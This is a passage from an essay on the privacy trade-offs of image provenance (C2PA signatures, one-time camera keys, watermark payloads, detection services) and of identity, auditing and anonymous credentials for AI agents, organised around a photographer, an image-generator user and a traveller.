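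The Pixel 10 uses a separate key and certificate for each image (Google, 2025). The phone still has to get its certificates from Google, but it doesn't need a user account to do so, because its hardware proves that the request comes from a genuine app on a secure device. Google also says that its certificate authority doesn't log IP addresses or other information that could connect a certificate to a user.

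Outsiders can check some of these protections more fully than others. Anyone with two Pixel photographs can see whether they were signed with different keys, but outsiders have to trust that the no-logging rule is followed. Even with separate keys, people can still link two pictures by their recorded locations or by what they show.

One-time certificates make revocation harder. If someone hacks a phone and signs fakes with it, an issuer that can't tell which certificates belong to the same phone can revoke only those on the fakes it has seen. To be sure of revoking the rest, it might have to revoke honest users' certificates too, as Nikon did. If a reader's software checks with the issuer whether a picture's certificate has been revoked, the issuer also learns which picture the reader is examining, because the certificate belongs to that picture alone. The software can avoid this by downloading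 the whole list of revoked certificates.

Some photographers want to show whom they work for without giving their names. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her, because a government could then force it to identify her. A zero-knowledge proof, like the one in a personhood credential, could show that the signer is on the agency's staff list without showing which member she is. But if someone on the list sent in a staged picture, the agency couldn't tell from the signature who it was.

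### Redaction and private edits

C2PA lets people remove some information from a manifest. For example, software can replace an assertion that contains the location and camera model with one that contains only the model. The record still shows that someone removed information and usually what kind, so that viewers can judge whether the removal was acceptable. Nobody can redact the list of actions, such as crops and colour changes, because it is essential to the picture's history.

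Redacting one copy doesn't change the others. If the photographer has stored the full manifest in a database, a watermark or fingerprint could lead a stranger back to the location she deleted from the file. Durable credentials are meant to recover lost information, so they can also recover information she removed deliberately unless someone updates the stored copy. Similarly, if she blurs a bystander's face, the camera's thumbnail may still show it.

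Paquin mentions more advanced cryptography as an alternative to redaction. A zero-knowledge proof could cover the blurring itself. Let X be the original picture, σ the camera's signature on it, pk the camera's public key and Y the published version. The photographer proves that she knows an X and a σ for which

Verify(pk, X, σ) = true and Y = blur(X)

A reader can check the proof with only the public key, Y and a description of the blur. Unlike an ordinary manifest, the proof doesn't require trust in the editing software, and it keeps the original private. However, proving something about millions of pixels takes much more computing than signing a hash, and the proof can't show whether the blur hides a bystander or a weapon.

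### The user of an image generator

Suppose a man generates a picture that mocks a politician. A watermark that means only "AI-made" reveals nothing about him, because every user's pictures carry the same mark. A watermark with a payload could identify his account. Thirty bits are enough to give each of a billion accounts its own number, and Google's SynthID-O has room for 136.

Google and Anthropic describe more limited uses of their watermarks, but another provider could embed account numbers without its users noticing. The photographer can open her camera's manifest and read it, but the man can't read an invisible watermark unless the provider gives him a tool that displays the full payload.

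A payload can lead to the person who made a picture without containing an account number. A random identifier for each picture is enough if the provider's log connects it to an account. California's law requires a unique identifier in the hidden disclosure, along with the time and date. A service that makes 8.64 million pictures a day averages 100 a second, so the time alone, if accurate to the second, would narrow the search to about 100 requests.

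The provider could also store a fingerprint of every picture with the account that requested it, which would let it identify the man even if the picture had no mark. His privacy therefore depends heavily on what the provider logs, how long it keeps the log and who can demand it. The log may also contain his prompts, including those for pictures he decided not to publish. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no provider has such a log.

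### What a checking service learns

Checking a mark also reveals information about the person who checks it. Suppose a journalist receives a leaked memo and wants to know whether an AI model wrote it. To use an online watermark detector, she has to upload the memo, possibly to a company that the memo is about. She also reveals her IP address, and her name if the service requires an account.

Checking a C2PA manifest attached to a picture can be more private than looking one up, because a program on the viewer's own computer can verify the hash and the signature. If the manifest is missing, the program has to search a database by watermark or fingerprint, and the database's operator learns that someone has a copy of the picture. If only three people had the picture before publication, the search could alert the operator to a leak.

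A detector that runs on her computer would keep the memo private, but it would let attackers test their forgeries as often as they liked. The EU's Code of Practice encourages shared detection services, but if a service forwards each upload to several companies to find the right detector, all of them receive the memo.

### The traveller

An agent's requests can expose why someone is buying something as well as what they buy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information to sell the ticket.

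Even a well-designed permission can reveal too much. In the earlier Costa Rica purchase, the airline received the $580 limit before it offered a seat for $540, so the airline could have asked for $579. The agent could get a signed offer before it shows the permission, or use a zero-knowledge proof that the price is within the limit. Either method would save the traveller up to $39 without weakening the airline's check.

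The signature on an agent's requests may reveal very little about the agent's user. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would let websites track that person. A key shared by millions of people hardly narrows down who the user is. But if she runs her own agent under her own domain, the signature identifies her at every website that checks it. Meunier and Major say an agent that isn't meant to identify itself should use a different protocol.

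Investigating a mistake requires more information. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Three agents handled the order: hers, the booking agency's and the airline's. To find out which one went wrong, an auditor needs records of the user's instructions, each agent's actions and each transfer of authority. The proposed system connects these records with a shared identifier.

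That identifier also lets services connect a person's activities. If the traveller's agent used it to book a clinic appointment, a hotel and a flight, the clinic, hotel and airline could combine their records. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier when the services don't need to compare records, or encrypting the shared one so that only a chosen auditor can read it. They also recommend storing hashes of conversations in public logs and keeping the conversations elsewhere.

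Hashing alone doesn't hide a short message. If a log contained the hash of a three-letter airport code, anyone could hash all 17,576 combinations of three letters and find the match. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing it prevents this. But as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out, the log entry still shows that something happened at a certain time, even if the message is perfectly hidden.

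Engineers discussed these problems in November 2026 at IETF 127, a standards meeting in San Francisco. The agenda for a session on auditing agents listed "Privacy & Scope" together and included a half-hour open discussion of what a future working group should cover. Flanagan, who took part in the wider discussions, argues that the purpose of identification should determine what an agent discloses. A service can often confirm that an agent is authorized to act without learning who authorized it.

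### Anonymous agents with limits

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way to do without individual identities for some purposes:

1. An agent registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that it meets a published policy, such as belonging to a registered company.
2. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement.
3. At a new website, the agent proves in zero knowledge that it has an endorsement and hasn't already used it there during the current period.
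4. The website, or a service working for it, issues a credential for a limited number of requests.

The website learns that the agent belongs to the anchor's group, but not which member it is or whether it has visited before. The website can still stop an agent that uses up its allowance. The anchor knows its members but can't tell from these proofs which websites they visit.

The design gives up some control over abuse. Suppose an anchor has endorsed 10,000 agents and one of them tries stolen passwords on an airline's website, slowly enough to stay within its limit. The airline can't use the agent's credential to block it. It can lower everyone's limit or refuse the anchor's whole group, which would shut out 9,999 honest agents. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that such abuse becomes harder to detect, that the system doesn't support audits, and that an agent could obtain several credentials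 if registration is cheap. They also warn that their draft has not yet had significant security analysis.

### Does certification cost more privacy?

The designs differ more within each strategy than a simple comparison of certificates and labels suggests.

| Design | What a stranger can learn | Whether the mark links two uses | Who might identify the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with one fixed key | Which key signed, and any recorded time and place | Yes | Whoever knows who owns the camera |
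| Pixel 10 with one-time keys | That a Pixel signed, and any recorded time and place | No | Google, if it kept logs despite its policy |
| "AI-made" watermark | Which company's tools made or edited the picture | No | The provider, through its log |
| Watermark with an account number | The account number, if the detector shows it | Yes, for anyone who can read it | The provider |
| Agent with an operator's shared key | Which operator sent the request | No | The operator |
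| Agent with one audit identifier everywhere | Which activities belong together | Yes | The operator, or services that combine records |
| Anonymous agent credential | Which group the agent belongs to | No | Nobody through the credential alone |

Certifying a photograph with a one-time key and no location can reveal less about a person than labelling a generated picture with a watermark that can be traced to a paying customer. Labelling can also identify people directly, as in the European Commission's guidance that agents should disclose whom they act for. An anonymous credential, which is a form of certification, would disclose less.

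Certification still tends to reveal more about people publicly. An "AI-made" label needs no name or place, whereas a photograph is better evidence if readers know when and where someone took it. The photographer can leave these details out, but an editor may then prefer a rival's picture that includes them. Not signing also becomes a greater disadvantage as more people sign, especially for witnesses without signing devices.

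With labelling, more of the privacy loss comes from what the provider knows. An online generator receives the prompt, the picture and often the user's payment details, while a camera can sign a photograph without sending it to the manufacturer. The user may never have a chance to refuse the watermark, and has to trust the provider's account of what data it keeps.

### Finding a person only after harm

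A compromise is to keep names out of the mark but allow someone to recover them after serious harm. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that when a request leaves an organisation, an opaque identifier should replace the chain of people and agents behind it, and only that organisation should keep the list connecting the two. Their aim is privacy, but the design could also support disclosure under a court order. An airline would see only a random number for an ordinary booking, and if the payment proved fraudulent, a judge could order the operator to name the customer behind that number.

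Even if the law is good, an employee could sell the list or a hacker could steal it. Encryption can divide the power to open an entry among several organisations so that, for example, any three of five can open it together, but no fewer. If each had an independent 5% chance of giving in to an improper demand, the chance that at least three would do so would be about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single organisation. The system would still work if two of the five closed.

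That calculation fails when one government can put pressure on all five organisations. The government may also decide what counts as harm, for example by making it a crime to insult the president or photograph the police. Requiring a court order then does not protect the photographer. Organisations in different countries would be harder to coerce together, but they would also respond more slowly to a legitimate request.

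Having no list also has drawbacks. Suppose a student uses an online generator to make a fake sexual image of a classmate. If the provider keeps no records, the police can use the watermark to identify the provider but not the person who requested the image. Compensation from the provider wouldn't stop the student from making another.

A victim of financial harm may not need to know who caused it. An anchor could collect a deposit from every agent it endorses and use the money to repay airlines for proven losses. Under Rescorla and Barnes' design, the anchor couldn't tell from the credential which agent caused a loss, so all the agents would share it, as they would with insurance. A dishonest agent would therefore have little reason to stop.

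The three people therefore need different arrangements. A recoverable name could send the photographer to prison, and her agency can check the picture and answer for publishing it, so the agency in Paquin's example is right not to want the list. For the image generator, the provider could keep a log that it deletes after 90 days and opens only under a court order. That would help a victim who complains promptly, without letting a later government search through years of satire, but it wouldn't identify anyone who used an open-weight model.

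The operator can handle most complaints without giving the traveller's name to anyone else. If her ticket is wrong, an auditor needs the records of that booking, and encrypting each task with a separate key would keep her clinic appointment out of the investigation. The airline would need her name from the operator only in a case such as fraud, although it will usually have it already because she must give it to board the plane.
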